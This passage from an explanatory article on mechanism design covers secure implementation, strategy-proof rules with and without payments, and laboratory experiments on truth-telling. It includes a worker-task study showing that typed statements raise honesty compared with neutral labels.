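Payments can give a rule this property. Suppose two flatmates want temperatures of 18 and 22 degrees, and each loses the square of the difference between the actual temperature and their ideal. The rule sets the temperature to the average of their reports and charges each flatmate the loss that the other's report implies. If both tell the truth, the temperature is 20, and each loses 4 and pays 4, for a payoff of −8. If the first flatmate reports 17 instead, the temperature is 19.5, and that flatmate loses 2.25 and pays 6.25, for a payoff of −8.5. A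 report that is wrong by d degrees always lowers the flatmate's payoff by d²/2, so telling the truth is the only best response and there is only one equilibrium.

To get this result, the flatmates have to pay a total of 8 to someone outside the group. A fixed refund couldn't solve this problem for all flatmates, because the total payment depends on how far apart their reports are.

Saijo and colleagues prove that no securely implementable rule for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to build a bridge, always picks the option with the higher total value, even with payments that don't have to add up to zero. A veto rule, under which the bridge is built only if nobody objects, is securely implementable, but it lets a person who would lose 1 block a bridge worth 100 to everyone else.

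The veto rule also meets the definition only because the status quo counts as an acceptable result in every case. If everyone wants the bridge but objects to it anyway, no one can change the decision alone. This is therefore an equilibrium, and the definition doesn't treat it as a failure.

The restrictions are even stricter when people choose a point on a line, such as a temperature, without payments. If each person has one ideal point and likes points less the further they are from it in either direction, every securely implementable rule is either dictatorial or Pareto inefficient. This excludes the median voter rule, which has equilibria like the one at 30 degrees.

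### Does uniqueness help in practice?

*Secure Implementation Experiments* (Cason, Saijo and colleagues, 2006) compared two strategy-proof mechanisms in the laboratory. One used payments like the flatmates' and had a single Nash equilibrium. The other was the pivotal mechanism for a yes-or-no decision, in which people pay only if their report changes the result. It had many equilibria, some of which led to the wrong decision. Participants played in pairs and chose from payoff tables, so they didn't need to understand the rules behind the payments.

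Saijo (2004), in *Design Science*, reports that the secure mechanism worked and the pivotal mechanism did not. But every false report in the secure mechanism also lowered the player's payoff, whereas many false reports in the pivotal mechanism did not. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether people did better because there was only one equilibrium or because they could see from their payoffs that lying was a mistake.

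Healy's public goods experiment supports the second explanation. In a mechanism from the same family as the pivotal mechanism, half of the decisions were truthful and the rest clustered around weakly dominated choices. A model in which people best-respond to others' recent choices fitted the behaviour well. Such people have no reason to switch to a truthful report if their current one pays just as much.

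More rules are available if we don't have to exclude every bad equilibrium. Velez and Brown (2019), in *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, consider only equilibria that are limits of behaviour in which people choose options with higher payoffs more often. Under a strategy-proof rule, telling the truth always gives at least as high a payoff as lying, so in such behaviour everyone tells the truth at least some of the time. This rules out any lie that would leave the liar worse off than the truth if the others reported preferences they might really have.

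This removes the equilibrium at 30 degrees, because if the others sometimes tell the truth, a person's own report sometimes decides the temperature, and asking for 30 is then a mistake. Velez and Brown prove that asking people directly for their preferences works under all common priors if and only if the rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy, as the median voter rule is. If everyone thinks that every combination of the others' preferences is possible, weak non-bossiness is enough, so the second-price auction works too. The auction can fail when a bidder with a value of 6 is sure that the rival's value is 10, because a truthful rival would bid 10, and the bidder could then bid 9, lose and pay nothing.

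### Honesty as a tie-breaker

Sometimes the designer can't remove a tie without changing the intended outcome. Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, give an example in which an employer asks two workers whether they are beginners or experts and uses the answers to assign tasks and pay. A beginner gets the same payoff from telling the truth as from claiming to be an expert, whatever the other worker reports. In the version they tested, the false claim raises the other worker's payoff by 2 and lowers the employer's by 2. The same kind of conflict arises in the game where one player chooses between the payoffs (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2).

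If both workers always claim to be experts, they are in an equilibrium that both like at least as much as honesty. Redesigning the questions can't remove this equilibrium. In any mechanism where honest behaviour is always a best response and produces the outcome the employer intends, a beginner can act exactly as an expert would. Doing so is also a best response, because a beginner values the outcomes intended for beginners and experts equally. Brown and colleagues credit this result to Repullo (1985).

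The argument assumes that the intended pay and tasks are fixed. If the employer could pay honest beginners one cent more, beginners would strictly prefer telling the truth to claiming to be experts. An employer who can't or won't do this has to rely on something other than the workers' payoffs.

One possibility is that players are what Dutta and Sen (2012) called partially honest. Karagözoğlu and colleagues describe partially honest people as strictly preferring to tell the truth when it leaves them no worse off than lying. They break ties by telling the truth, whereas a minimally altruistic player breaks them by choosing what is better for another player. A partially honest beginner would admit to being a beginner, even though this lowers the other worker's payoff.

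Partial honesty would also solve the forecaster's problem without changing the fee. A partially honest forecaster reports the weather correctly even if the organiser ignores the report, so the organiser has a reason to act on it. The equilibrium in which the forecaster says "dry" every day disappears, and the organiser's expected payoff is 3.

Brown and colleagues tested whether people are honest enough for this to work. They ran an experiment with 159 participants at Texas A&M University, two-thirds of whom played workers. In one version, workers chose between options with neutral labels. In another, they had to type a statement such as "I am an expert". The payoffs were the same in both.

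The researchers also tried adding a third option, to leave the question unanswered. If the other worker chose it, a beginner who claimed to be an expert would lose 2 compared with telling the truth. This made the false claim weakly dominated.

| Version | Share of beginners' choices that were truthful |
|---|---|
| Neutral labels | 20% |
| Neutral labels, with a third option | 27% |
| Typed statements | 65% |
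| Typed statements, with a third option | 51% |

Compared with neutral labels, having to type a false statement raised the employer's average payoff by $0.90, from $3.27, and lowered the two workers' combined payoff by $1.01. Making the false claim weakly dominated had a much smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. Workers left the question unanswered less than 5% of the time, so the false claim cost a beginner only 5 to 9 cents on average. Paying honest beginners an extra cent would probably also have had little effect.

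With neutral labels, beginners helped the other worker at the employer's expense in about 80% of their choices. This figure doesn't isolate how people break ties, because workers met new partners from the same small group in every round. A worker who claimed to be an expert may have hoped that others would do the same, raising that worker's own payoff in later rounds.

Unlike non-bossiness and secure implementation, partial honesty doesn't require the designer to give up any particular outcome in advance, but it depends on how honest the people involved are. About a third of the beginners' choices were still false when they had to type a statement. Partial honesty also works only if the harmful choice involves a lie. The caretaker on a flat fee can use the worse method without lying, unless the employer asks which method they used.
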